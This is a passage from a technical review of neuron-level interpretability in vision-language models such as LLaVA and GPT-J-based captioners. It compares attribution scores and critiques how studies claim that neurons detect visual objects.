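Krojer and colleagues also checked which layer the closest stored vectors came from. Image tokens at the input mostly matched text vectors from the language model's middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than the first ones. The projector thus seems to produce something like the representation a language model builds after processing a phrase for several layers. This falls between the two possibilities at the start of this section, because the projector's output already contains much of the meaning, but not in the form of a vocabulary word.

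The training task appears to cause this. When Krojer and colleagues trained a projector only to help the model answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the share of readable tokens fell by 34 percentage points. The tokens that were still readable mostly matched generic words such as "upper" and "background".

Image tokens also carry information that is hard to express as a word. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) applied independent component analysis to the image tokens of three models. This method splits a set of vectors into statistically independent directions. Some directions were specific to an object category, such as zebras or broccoli, and others to a region of the picture. In Qwen3-VL, the directions for position became much more common in later layers. A few directions seemed to respond to colour, though the team gives only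 examples of these. A word-based readout would miss a neuron that responds to the upper left of the picture, even if the model used that neuron's output to describe the scene.

A close match between an image token and a phrase means only that the two are similar, and Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions they found affect what the models write. Even if the projector supplies the concept of a horse, the language model still has to raise the score of the token "horse" at the position where it writes the caption.

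### Neurons at image positions and at the word position

Since only attention moves information between positions, a neuron can contribute to a caption in two quite different places: at an image position, or at the word position, where the model predicts the next word. At the word position, its output vector goes straight into the residual stream that the unembedding will score. If U is the unembedding, and later layers and normalisation are left out, its direct effect on the logits is

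A_k · U w_out

At an image position, the same neuron has no direct effect on the next word, and its effect through a later attention head is

α · A_k · U V w_out

where α is the share of attention that the word position gives to the patch, and V is the head's matrix, as in the formula for second-order effects in CLIP. A neuron in the final layer can never affect the next word from an image position, because no attention layer follows it.

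The extra matrix V also affects what decoded tokens mean. The tokens are computed from U w_out, so they describe a neuron's direct effect at the word position. For a neuron active at an image position, they are accurate only if V roughly preserves the directions that stand for words. This caveat applies to all the highest-scoring neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues list, because they are active at particular image patches. Neurons active at the word position avoid this problem, but they may be producing LM runoff, which means responding to the caption so far and not to the picture.

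Neo and colleagues tested when LLaVA transfers information about an object by blocking attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position. On 100 questions that LLaVA normally answered correctly, blocking it in the first ten layers had no effect, and blocking it in layers 15 to 24 lowered accuracy to 82%. Blocking it in every layer lowered accuracy only to 67%, so there must be other routes, one of which runs through the text of the user's request. *What's in the Image?* reports that a model could still describe a picture when the words it generated could get image information only through the request's tokens. A neuron at one of those text positions could also help to turn the picture into words. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that the route a model normally uses depends on the task,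 and that blocking one route can make the model fall back on another.

Fan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with the output of its feed-forward layers set to zero at all image positions. Its average score over a range of benchmarks fell only from 52.7 to 51.4, with a larger drop on tasks that involve locating objects. Inserting the image tokens directly at layer 4, 5 or 6 also did not lower the average. LLaVA's architecture can evidently do most of these tasks without any neurons acting on image tokens. But the rest of the model could adapt during training, so the ordinary LLaVA may rely on such neurons more than these scores suggest. None of the benchmarks was a captioning task, and the language model in LiMBeR-BEIT is frozen, so it could not adapt in this way.

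Image tokens also change less than text tokens as they pass through many of these models. In the models with a frozen language model, Krojer and colleagues found that an image token's cosine similarity to its own input often stayed above .8 until the middle layers, while a text token's often fell below .4 by layer 4. One reason is that image token vectors are often 10 to 100 times longer, so the same neuron output changes their direction less. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced the image tokens in the last three layers of PaliGemma with their states from layers 2 to 4, and the output barely changed. However, the image information may already have reached the word position before those last layers, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. The pattern also does not hold in Qwen2-VL, whose language model was trained on images too, and where the similarity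 fell from .96 to .10.

### When text comes before the image

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Kitano and colleagues point out that the usual input formats of the models they tested put the user's instruction after the image, so the instruction cannot change the image tokens. The same is true of LiMBeR-BEIT, where "A picture of" follows the image. So for a given picture, a neuron's activation on a patch is the same whether the model is about to write "man" or "horse". Whatever makes the model write one word rather than the other has to come from attention and from neurons at later positions.

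The situation changes if the text comes before the image. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 questions followed by pictures of simple coloured shapes. They trained linear classifiers to tell from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance in every layer when there was no text before the picture or the text only listed objects.

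The team then averaged the difference between an object's tokens when the question was about that object and when it was not. Adding this average difference to another object's tokens, or subtracting it from the original object's, changed the model's answers as intended on about 60% of counting questions and nearly all yes/no and spatial ones. Random vectors of the same length worked less well. The model therefore uses this signal, or something close to it, to tell which object a question is about.

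In later layers the text also changed how strongly the tokens represented particular properties. An instruction to focus on shape strengthened the direction for an object's shape much more than the one for its colour, and an instruction about colour did the reverse. To test whether such changes affect the answer, Song and colleagues froze the tokens of the object in question from a chosen layer onward. This narrowed the gap between the logit of the right colour and that of another object's colour, even when they froze only the last layers. But freezing stops all processing at those positions, so the result does not isolate the effect of strengthening colour or shape. It also does not show how much of the change comes from feed-forward neurons and how much from attention, which has to bring in the information from the text.

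The order of the input can therefore affect the results of single-neuron studies. A neuron that is active on a red heart when the question asks about red shapes may be less active on the same heart when the question asks about blue ones.

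## How a neuron is credited with a word in the caption

A model such as LLaVA has hundreds of thousands of feed-forward neurons, any of which could help produce a given word in a caption. Researchers narrow the search with an attribution score, which estimates how much one neuron contributed to one output token. They compute the score for every neuron and examine the highest-scoring ones. Most findings about captioning neurons therefore cover only the neurons that a particular score selected.

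High activation alone doesn't show that a neuron contributed to a word, because a highly active neuron can add a vector unrelated to that word. Pan and colleagues included a baseline that picks the neurons with the highest activations at the final position. For the word "church" in LLaVA, one of the baseline's top three neurons was L39.U212, whose decoded tokens include "1", a hyphen and a line break.

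Attribution differs from causal effect, which is the change in the output when a researcher removes the neuron and runs the model again. Measuring causal effects one neuron at a time takes too long, because GPT-J would need more than 450,000 runs for a single word, and 196 times as many to test each neuron separately at each image token. An attribution score needs far fewer runs, but it relies on assumptions about how a neuron affects the word.

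### The gradient score

Schwettmann and colleagues score neurons for the first noun in the caption, because the model's earlier words influence it less than they influence later nouns. If the noun consists of several tokens, they use the first. The score of neuron k at image patch p for token c is

g = Z · ∂y_c/∂Z

Here Z is the neuron's pre-activation at that patch, the value w_in · h that enters the activation function, and y_c is the logit of c. The derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when Z changes slightly. A single backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, gives this derivative for every neuron and patch.

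The product estimates, to first order, the effect of ablating the neuron. Suppose that Z is 4 and the logit rises by 0.3 for each unit of Z. If the relation were linear, setting Z to zero would lower the logit by 1.2. GELU maps zero to zero, so setting Z to zero is the same as removing the neuron at that patch. The derivative covers every route from the patch to the word, including routes through later neurons and through changes in where attention heads attend.

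The relation is not linear, though, and Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic. Some of the error comes from GELU. At Z = 1, its output is 0.84 but its slope is 1.08, so the score is about 29% too high even if everything after the neuron is linear. Below about −0.75, the slope is negative, which gives the score the wrong sign. These errors nearly vanish for strongly active neurons, where GELU is almost linear.

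Attention can cause larger errors. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one patch, a small change in a neuron at that patch may hardly affect the head, while removing the neuron might redirect the head's attention. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the derivative over many values between zero and the neuron's actual activation, but it needs more passes through the model.

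### The direct score

Pan and colleagues avoid gradients by using the fact that the residual stream is a sum. With normalisation left out, the logit of token t at the final position is

y_t = u_t · h_0 + Σ_l u_t · a_l + Σ_l Σ_k A_l,k (u_t · w_out,l,k)

where u_t is the row of the unembedding for t, h_0 is the input vector at that position, and a_l is the attention output of layer l. The last sum has one term for each feed-forward neuron, and this term is the neuron's score:

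s = A (u_t · w_out)

A is the activation at the final position, just before the model writes t. Pan and colleagues compute the score for every noun in the caption and rank neurons from all layers together.

The equation splits the logit into terms without a first-order approximation, but the score measures only a neuron's direct effect. It leaves out the attention terms, which carry all the influence that neurons at the image patches have on the final position.

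The score also doesn't distinguish a neuron that responds to the picture from one that predicts the word from the caption so far. This is a bigger problem for this score than for the gradient score, because Pan and colleagues also score nouns late in the caption.

The direct score favours neurons with readable decoded tokens, because the product u_t · w_out also determines those tokens. For "church" in LLaVA, the top neuron is L31.U9192, which decodes to "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche" and "Kirchen". Pan and colleagues used BERTScore to compare the target word with the decoded tokens of each method's top ten neurons. In LLaVA, the result was 0.794 for the direct score and 0.652 for the gradient score. The direct score would tend to have this advantage even if its top neurons mattered less to the caption than the gradient score's.

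### A worked example

The two scores can rank the same neurons in opposite order. In an invented example, a model is about to write "horse". Neuron E, in an early layer, is active on the patch that shows the horse, but its output vector barely raises the model's score for that word directly. A later attention head carries E's output to the final position, where it activates neuron L in a late layer. L's output vector strongly raises the score for "horse". For simplicity, the activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged.

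E's activation on the patch is 4. The head gives the patch 20% of its attention, so 0.8 arrives at the final position, and each unit that arrives raises L's activation by 3. E therefore accounts for 2.4 of L's activation of 3. Each unit of L's activation adds 0.5 to the logit, so E adds 1.2 through L.

| | Early neuron E | Late neuron L |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the horse patch | 4 | 1 |
| Activation at the final position | 0.5 | 3 |
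| Direct effect on "horse" per unit of activation | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Derivative of the logit at the patch | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Gradient score, at the patch | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Direct score, at the final position | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

L's derivative at the patch is tiny because few attention layers come after L and those layers attend weakly to the patch. E ranks far above L on the gradient score but far below it on the direct score.

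Both rankings are valid. Removing E at the patch would lower the logit by 1.2, and removing L at the final position would lower it by 1.5. But most of what L adds depends on E, so adding the two scores would count the same 1.2 twice.

The choice of position matters as much as the choice of formula. At the final position, L's gradient score would also be 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. No later layer can alter the effect of a neuron in the last layer, so the two formulas always agree for such a neuron at that position, apart from normalisation and the curve of the activation function.

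Fang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the direct score misses contributions that pass through attention, so they use the neuron's activation as a second indicator. They apply a softmax to the direct scores of all neurons and another to their activations, then give each neuron the larger of its two results. They also set a neuron's direct score to zero unless the target word is the one it raises most. Using activation brings back the problem that a neuron can be highly active without any later layer using what it writes.

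Fang and colleagues compared their score with six others in GILL, a model that can produce both text and images. They again used BERTScore to measure how well the tokens decoded from each score's top neurons matched captions of the images. Their score reached 0.640, the direct score 0.618, and gradient times activation 0.486. Ranking neurons by the measured causal effect of their activations gave 0.273, the lowest result. Either those measurements were very noisy, or the test depends more on how readable the neurons' output vectors are than on how much the neurons influence the output. In both cases, the test is a poor guide to which attribution score is most accurate.

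### Painting the object out

The gradient and direct scores both use a single picture, so neither checks whether a neuron would behave differently without the object. Sato and Takagi check this by running MiniGPT-4 on a photograph and on a copy with the object painted out. For each neuron and each image token, they compute the difference

V = A(original) − A(painted out)

A neuron becomes a candidate if V exceeds a threshold at one or more image tokens. Sato and Takagi then give the model the prompt "The image shows a" and keep the candidates for which

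A · ∂y_c/∂A

exceeds a second threshold, where c is the token for the object. This is the gradient score with the activation in place of the pre-activation, which removes the error caused by the curve of the activation function.

In the worked example, suppose that painting out the horse lowers E's activation on the patch from 4 to 0.5 and L's from 1 to 0.8. With a difference threshold of 1, E would pass because its activation falls by 3.5, and L would fail because its activation falls by only 0.2. L could pass only if it responded to the horse at the image tokens, no matter how strongly it promotes the word at the final position.

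They used only pictures where the object's name appears in the caption of the original but not in the caption of the painted-out copy, which left 90 pictures of 30 kinds of object. They set the thresholds by hand, so another team could choose different ones and end up with different neurons. The published thresholds for V range from 0.8 for an umbrella to 2.5 for a banana. Those for the gradient range from 0 for an airplane, which only requires the gradient to be positive, to 0.002 for scissors.

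The comparison is still better evidence than a single activation that a neuron responds to the image. Its main weakness is that painting out a bear also removes fur, edges and other fine detail. A neuron that responds to sharp texture could pass the first filter, and would also pass the second if it happened to raise the logit of "bear".

The gradient and direct scores share a limitation, in that both may select neurons that promote only part of a word. For a pizza, the selected neurons include L30.U873, which decodes to "P", "PP" and "PE", and L25.U6248, which decodes to "p" and "pp". Llama-2 probably splits "pizza" into pieces that begin with "p", so these neurons may have been selected for promoting a letter that starts many other words. In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier methods because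 these identify neurons only for single tokens and rely on the language model's vocabulary.

### Disrupting attention heads

*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) describes HONES, a method that covers several tasks, including captioning. HONES disturbs the attention heads that supply a neuron with information, without changing the image, and measures how much the neuron's direct contribution falls.

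1. Replace the output of one attention head with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and measure how much the captions get worse. The measure is BLEU-4, which counts short word sequences shared with human captions. Repeat for the other heads and keep the most important ones, 30 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

2. Compute each neuron's direct contribution at the last position of the input, c = A (w_out · u_y). The vector u_y stands for the whole human-written caption text. It is a weighted sum of the unembedding vectors of all its tokens, scaled to length 1.

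3. Disrupt each important head h in turn, and compute the contribution again as c_h.

4. Average the drops over the images, then combine them across heads:

I = Σ_h w_h · mean[max(0, c − c_h)]

where w_h is the head's share of the total importance of the selected heads. Wang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the highest I.

The weights in step 2 are larger for rarer tokens. A token that appears in the captions of n out of N images has the weight log((N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 1. With the paper's 7,000 images, a token in every image's captions has a weight of 1, and a token in the captions of 70 images has a weight of about 5.6.

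If disrupting the head in the worked example blocked E's signal completely, L's activation would fall from 3 to 0.6. Its direct contribution to "horse" would drop from 1.5 to 0.3, so L would score 1.2. E would score zero because the head comes after E in the model, so disrupting it would leave E's own contribution at the final position at 0.05.

HONES improves on the direct score because it doesn't give a high rank to a neuron that adds the same amount to "man" whatever the heads output. Wang and colleagues also report that masking the neurons HONES selects harms question answering more than masking those with the highest direct scores.

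A high HONES score is not quite enough to credit a neuron with a word in the caption. Wang and colleagues measure the neuron's contribution before the model has written anything, when the next token may just be "A", and compare it with the content of entire captions. The important heads need not carry image information either, since disrupting a head that handles grammar would also lower BLEU-4. The formula also sets negative drops to zero before averaging, so a neuron whose contribution falls on half the images and rises equally on the other half gets a positive score, even though its average drop is zero.

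### Why the studies point to different layers

Pan and colleagues tested a third model besides LLaVA and InstructBLIP, called mPLUG-Owl2. The table below compares where the studies found their highest-scoring neurons.

| Study | Language model | Position of the activation | Layers of the top neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 layers | image patches | mostly 5 to 10 |
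| Pan and colleagues | LLaVA, 40 layers; InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, 32 each | final position | high layers |
| Sato and Takagi | MiniGPT-4, 32 layers | image tokens | middle to late |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | last position of the input | 10 to 20 and above 25 |

Schwettmann and colleagues list the 20 highest-scoring entries for each of seven random COCO images. Of these 140 entries, 106 are in layers 5 to 10, and none is above layer 20.

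The worked example accounts for much of the difference between the first two rows. At an image patch, an early neuron has many later attention layers that can carry its output to the word, while a late neuron has few. At the final position, a late neuron can contribute directly to the prediction of the word. An early neuron there often works by activating later neurons, an effect the direct score leaves out.

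The studies also used different models, so the table alone cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Sato and Takagi applied three of the methods to the same model, MiniGPT-4. The gradient score tended to select neurons in earlier layers, their own method tended to select neurons in middle to late layers, and the direct score selected neurons mostly in the final layer. The gradient score's tendency towards early layers therefore isn't limited to GPT-J or to an image encoder trained without language. Measuring at image tokens doesn't by itself lead to early neurons either, since Sato and Takagi's method also measures there but tends to select later ones.

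Sato and Takagi's result for the direct score is less reliable. They describe averaging the scores of both earlier methods over the image tokens, but Pan and colleagues designed the direct score for the final position. A last-layer neuron at an image token cannot affect the next word, so the peak in the final layer may come from using the formula where its assumption fails.

Pan and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, though for only one photograph, of a church. In each of three models, the direct score's top three neurons were in later layers on average than the gradient score's. They were in layers 31, 34 and 39 of LLaVA (against 24, 9 and 20 for the gradient score), layers 29, 27 and 21 of InstructBLIP (against 28, 4 and 17), and layers 25, 29 and 31 of mPLUG-Owl2 (against 15, 19 and 13). The two scores shared no top-three neurons in any of these models.

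The neurons that the gradient score picks in LLaVA and InstructBLIP are also spread over a wider range of layers than in GPT-J, where they fall in layers 5 to 10. This could be an effect of the model or just chance in a sample of three. GILL departs further from the pattern. Fang and colleagues show the top neurons for "horse", "dog" and "ship" by their best gradient-based score, in layers 28, 28 and 26 of a 32-layer model. So gradients do not always favour early layers, and a gradient taken at the final position would be expected to favour late ones.

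The design of HONES partly determines which layers it scores highly. A neuron's contribution can fall only if a disrupted head comes before it, so neurons below the first important head always score zero. Wang and colleagues found important heads most often in the middle layers, and in captioning the middle and late layers carried more weight.

Where these neurons appear also depends on the task. With the same models and method, neurons for matching images to captions were most common in the middle layers, while neurons for captioning were more common in the deeper ones. Matching requires only a yes or no answer, so it relies less on neurons that produce the names of objects.

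None of these studies applied all four methods to one model, each at its intended position. The evidence so far suggests that the choice of method explains most of the gap between early and late layers, but it is too limited to show how much the choice of model adds.

### Units that score highly for unrelated pictures

Some neurons in the lists of Schwettmann and colleagues are hard cases for any attribution score, because they rank highly although their decoded tokens have no obvious connection to the images. L9.u15864 decodes to "lihood", "/**", "Advertisements" and pieces of punctuation, yet it is among the top 20 entries for five of the seven images. Judging by the other neurons on those lists, these images show different things, including sports players, a house or a meal, and water. L10.u4819, whose decoded tokens are mostly broken characters and punctuation, appears for three images.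 L10.u927 also appears for three images, decodes to word fragments, and has the highest score for one of them.

The same neuron would almost never appear by chance on five lists of 20 drawn from more than 450,000 neurons. Neurons that recur this often do something that regularly results in a high score, but we can't tell from the score what it is.

The neurons may raise the logits of many words at once. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient score uses only one word's logit, so a neuron that raises every logit would get credit for "horse", "boat" or any other noun. Scoring the difference between the logits of "horse" and "boat" would remove this credit.

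The neurons might also help with captioning in general. Schwettmann and colleagues always score the first noun after "A picture of", so a neuron that makes nouns more likely at that point would rank highly for most pictures. It would affect the caption but have no special link to horses or water. A comparison with a second noun would also reveal this.

A third explanation is that the units affect attention or pass later layers information that the unembedding cannot decode. Jiang and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that control where the model stores information about the whole image, and L9.u15864 could have a similar role in GPT-J, though nobody has tested this.

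The lists also suggest why a neuron with an unrelated output can score well. In one image, 19 of the 20 entries are for patch 132. In another, 15 are for patch 119, and the neurons there decode to birds, aircraft, boats, larvae and islands. If later layers draw heavily on one patch, the derivative can be large for many neurons there, and any of them with a large pre-activation may reach the list.

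The scores are small. For the picture with birds and aircraft, the top 20 add up to about 0.15. If that sum is treated as a change in the logit, it would multiply the odds of the word by only about 1.17.

To exclude unreadable neurons from their analyses of meaning, Schwettmann and colleagues keep a neuron only if at least seven of its ten top decoded tokens are English dictionary words of three or more letters. This removes about half of the high-scoring neurons. The filter checks whether the tokens are words but not whether they fit the picture. L9.u3561, for example, appears for three of the seven images and decodes to "mix", "CRC", "critically", "gulf" and "mechanically".

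The direct score would usually rank such units low, because their output vectors add little to the word's logit. That would be right for a unit that raises every logit slightly, but wrong for one that affects the word through later layers. Sato and Takagi's first filter suits the problem better because it removes a unit that is equally active with and without the object, regardless of its decoded tokens.

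Sato and Takagi's results also show that unreadable tokens are a poor reason to discard a neuron. L29.U1308 in MiniGPT-4 decodes to "dorf", "tring" and other fragments, much like the recurring units in GPT-J. Yet it was among the selected neurons whose activation fell most when the researchers painted a pizza out of the image.

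## Whether the neurons pick out visual features

A high attribution score suggests that a neuron helped to produce a word, but not what in the picture made the neuron active. To show that a neuron encodes a visual feature, such as a horse, researchers have to establish three things, each harder than the one before:

1. The neuron is active on image tokens that show a horse.
2. It is much less active on image tokens that show other things, in the same picture and in other pictures.
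3. Both of these hold in new pictures, with different horses in different parts of the frame.

Many papers present a heatmap, which colours a picture by how active a neuron is on each patch. A heatmap of one picture can meet only the first requirement. Suppose it is brightest on a horse in a field. The neuron may respond to horses, to animals in general, to brown fur or to the middle of the picture. The other patches show only grass and sky, so the heatmap rules out very little. Heatmaps also tend to show relative activation. Every neuron has patches where it is most active, even if it is almost as active everywhere else, so marking the top 5% of patches always produces a bright region.

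### Overlap with the outline of the object

Schwettmann and colleagues measured how well the bright regions match objects. They used COCO photographs from 12 categories with a single annotated object, for which COCO supplies an outline. For each neuron, they arranged the activations on the 196 image tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged it to 224 by 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the original points. They kept only the pixels above the 95th percentile and compared this mask with the object's outline, using intersection over union (IoU):

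IoU = area in both the mask and the object / area in at least one of them

IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the mask and the object each cover 10 patches and share 5 of them, the IoU is 5/15, or .33.

In all 12 categories, the neurons with high attribution scores matched the object better than random neurons from the same layers, but the values for single neurons vary widely. The supplement lists the top neurons for eight pictures, and 25 of the 45 different neuron-picture pairs have an IoU below .20. In three of the pictures, no listed neuron scores above .18. The table gives some of the values, with decoded tokens from other parts of the paper.

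| COCO picture | Neuron | Decoded tokens | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181859 | L7.u15772 | animals, embryos, kittens | .68 |
| 108864 | L7.u3273 | ride, riders, rides | .53 |
| 108864 | L6.u11916 | herd, loads, racing | .52 |
| 108864 | L14.u2019 | horses, racing, ponies | .36 |
| 108864 | L9.u5970 | construct, performance, global | .32 |
| 430973 | L8.u13681 | sandwiches, foods, salad | .45 |
| 430973 | L11.u14710 | Search, Follow, Early | .41 |
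| 438269 | L5.u4923 | birds, cages, species | .23 |
| 507042 | L5.u4923 | birds, cages, species | .11 |

The horse detector L14.u2019 has an IoU of .36. This is well above chance, as a randomly placed mask covering 5% of the picture would score about .03 on an object of the same size. But two neurons with less specific decoded tokens match the object in the same picture better, and L9.u5970, whose decoded tokens have nothing to do with horses, does almost as well. Several neurons can therefore be active on the same object for different reasons, which can't be determined from the overlap. Because each picture has only one annotated object, a neuron that responds to whatever stands out from the background would also score well.

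Low scores are hard to interpret too. If Schwettmann and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each picture, each mask covers 5% of its picture. An object that fills a quarter of the picture can then score at most .20, even if every pixel of the mask lies on it. The limit is the same for an object that fills only 1%. A score of .18 may therefore be close to the best possible, or it may mean that the neuron mostly responds to something else.

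In picture 108864, the averaged activations of all the top neurons score .68. Because the mask covers 5% of the picture, the object must fill between 3.4% and 7.4% of the picture, which means that between 44% and 65% of the most active area of the horse neuron, L14.u2019, lies on the object. The group of neurons therefore locates the object considerably better than the horse neuron does.

A neuron can also score low because the image encoder has spread information about the object to other patches. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a test with shapes on a blank canvas, each marked with a letter. When the researchers stopped all text tokens from attending to the image tokens around one shape, the model still named that shape's letter in 100% of cases. When they blocked every image token closer to that shape than to any other, the model named the letter in 84.2% of cases. The information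 stayed in place when panels separated the shapes.

Neo and colleagues replaced image tokens in LLaVA and found that, in ordinary pictures, information about an object is mostly in the tokens that cover it. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three models, where replacing an object's tokens did more harm than replacing even the tokens with the largest gradients. It therefore makes sense to look for a neuron's activity on the object itself, but a poor match doesn't prove that the neuron doesn't respond to the object.

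The comparison with random neurons also has a weakness. A neuron's gradient score is high only if the neuron has a large pre-activation at a patch that affects the word. If the patches that affect the word "horse" are mostly on the horse, the score will select neurons that are active there, whatever they normally respond to, whereas random neurons aren't selected for this activity. A fairer comparison would use neurons that scored highly for another picture, or test the chosen neurons on pictures that weren't used to choose them.

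### Ten kinds of picture

Schwettmann and colleagues used new pictures in a second test, which addresses the second requirement more directly. They acknowledged that their method might simply find neurons that are highly active on all pictures.

The researchers chose ten varied ImageNet classes and took 200 random training pictures from each. For every picture, they found the 100 neurons with the highest attribution scores and kept those with readable decoded tokens. For each class, they then selected the 20 neurons kept for the most pictures. They measured the average activation of these neurons over all patches of a separate set of validation pictures from each of the ten classes.

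Each group of neurons was most active on the class of images used to select it. This is good evidence that the method doesn't just select neurons that are active on everything, and that each group's preference for its class carries over to new images.

However, the result describes groups of 20 neurons, so a few selective neurons could produce it even if the others responded equally to every class. The published comparison also divides each group's activation for a class by that group's highest activation for any class. This makes the classes easy to compare but hides how strongly the neurons respond in absolute terms.

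Averaging over all patches discards the location of the activity as well. A neuron that responded to the sea would be more active on pictures of ships than on pictures of furniture, and would be mistaken for a ship neuron. Using varied classes also makes the test easier, because a neuron that responds to animals in general would be more active on a dog than on a lorry. To find out whether L14.u2019 responds specifically to horses, researchers would have to compare its activity on horses with its activity on zebras, donkeys and cows.

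### Heatmaps and shuffled patches in LLaVA

Pan and colleagues made similar heatmaps for LLaVA, whose 256 image tokens form a 16-by-16 grid. They averaged the activations of the top 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons for a noun and again marked the top 5%. For a photograph that LLaVA captions as a small owl on a metal pole in a grassy field, they show separate maps for "owl", "metal", "pole" and "field". They report that the neurons respond mainly to the parts of the picture that match their noun.

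The heatmaps are in one respect a better test than the overlap measurement in GPT-J. Pan and colleagues choose neurons by their contribution at the final position, but the heatmaps show activations at the image tokens, which the direct score doesn't use. The selection method therefore doesn't guarantee that "owl" neurons will match the patches showing an owl. Separate maps for several nouns in one picture also help, since a neuron that responded to anything in the foreground would produce the same map for the owl and the pole. But these are selected examples, without IoU values or maps of random neurons for comparison.

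The maps change little between the top neuron and the average of the top 1,000, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. It could also mean that most neurons in the list share a broad response to the same patches. A map of 1,000 random neurons would help decide between these explanations.

To test whether the neurons depend on position, Pan and colleagues shuffled the image tokens before the language model received them. They then found the top neurons for each noun again and calculated what share of the original ones remained:

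r_k = (number of neurons in both top-k lists) / k

They did this for 1,000 captioned photographs from Flickr, with k set to 10, 100 and 1,000. The lists stayed more similar with the direct score than with the gradient score in both LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

Shuffling image tokens changes only the order in which the language model receives them, which is different from moving a horse from the left of a picture to the right. The image encoder has already processed the picture in its original arrangement, so each token can still carry information about where its patch was and what surrounded it. In InstructBLIP, image tokens don't correspond to patches, so shuffling them doesn't rearrange patches.

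The measure is also biased towards a stable result. Pan and colleagues include only nouns that appear in the captions both before and after the shuffle, which leaves out cases where shuffling stopped the model from naming the object. The second factor in the direct score, A (u_t · w_out), depends only on the model's weights, so neurons that strongly promote "horse" will tend to reappear in the list whenever the model writes "horse", even if their activity at the image tokens has changed completely.

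The same problem affects their test across pictures. For five pictures containing the same noun, they measured the share of neurons that appeared in all five top-100 lists. It was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP, compared with mostly under 10% and under 30%, respectively, for the gradient score. This is far more overlap than chance would produce, and it shows that the models use some of the same neurons whenever they write a given noun, but those neurons need not respond to the same visual feature.

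### Why the specificity scores are circular

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the neurons are specific to particular concepts. They took the top neuron from each of many pictures and calculated its direct score for two sets of vocabulary tokens, the "related" tokens that the neuron promotes most and random tokens. They call the average score S@m, where m is the number of tokens in each set. With ten tokens per set, the average was 2.333 for related tokens and 0.014 for random tokens in LLaVA, and 1.774 and 0.008 in InstructBLIP.

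The gap looks impressive, but it follows almost entirely from the definition. For one neuron in one picture, the activation A is the same whichever token the formula uses. Dividing the related score by the random score therefore cancels it:

related / random = average of (u_t · w_out) over related tokens / average of (u_t · w_out) over random tokens

Nothing on the right depends on the picture. The related tokens are the ones with the highest values of u_t · w_out, so any neuron with a positive activation would score higher on them, even one that was equally active on every picture in the dataset. S@m measures how strongly a neuron's output vector favours a few words. Pan and colleagues had used the same score to choose the neurons, so the neurons were likely to do well on it.

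For some pictures they also plot how the top neuron for each noun scores on the caption's other nouns. Here the activation can differ from noun to noun, but the score still contains u_t · w_out, so a neuron that promotes "hat" would score low on "man" even if it were equally active for both.

An independent test would have to use the activation itself, measured at the image tokens. The researchers would choose the neuron in advance, then run the model on new pictures labeled by people or by another source unrelated to the neuron. The pictures without a horse should include similar animals and the places where horses usually appear. One suitable measure is how often the neuron is more active on a random patch of horse than on a random patch of something else. A neuron whose activation was unrelated to horses would score about 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

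### Neurons that can pass for object detectors

Some neurons respond to the background. Schwettmann and colleagues describe L12.u9058, which decodes to words such as "swimming", "fishes" and "water" and is most active on water in many different scenes. It seems to encode water well, but not the boats and surfers that often appear with it. A segmentation test can show this, because the neuron's active region would surround a boat instead of covering it.

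Overlapping objects are harder to separate. L7.u3273, the neuron for "ride" and "riders", matches the object in picture 108864 better than the horse neuron does. L7.u3273 and L6.u11916 both rank highly for another photograph, where most of the top neurons decode to words about cars, trucks and drivers, although L6.u11916's decoded tokens include "horses". Both neurons may respond to things that carry people. Checking this would require pictures of horses without riders and of riders on bicycles, because a rider covers part of the horse in most riding photographs.

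L7.u15772 has the highest IoU of any single neuron in the supplement, but its decoded tokens suggest animals and young animals in general. If the annotated object is a dog, a perfect match would fit a dog neuron, a mammal neuron or an animal neuron equally well. A neuron that responds to a broad class still encodes a visual feature, but its label should be no narrower than the evidence allows.

Alternatively, a neuron may be active at the same patch whatever the picture shows. Patch 119 dominates one of the lists of high-scoring neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues published, and it also accounts for 6 of the 20 entries for an unrelated sports photograph. If the numbering runs row by row, this patch is close to the centre, where photographers often place their subject. A neuron that was always active there would match many objects fairly well without responding to any of them.

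Some image tokens attract activity for reasons unrelated to their content. *See What You Are Told* (2025) describes image tokens that receive a lot of attention although they are irrelevant to the word in question. Their residual-stream vectors have extremely large values in the same few dimensions as the vector of the token that marks the beginning of the text. Fan and colleagues found that such tokens are already nearly identical across pictures when they enter the language model, with a similarity above .95. A feed-forward neuron whose input vector weights those dimensions heavily would be active on these tokens in almost any picture.

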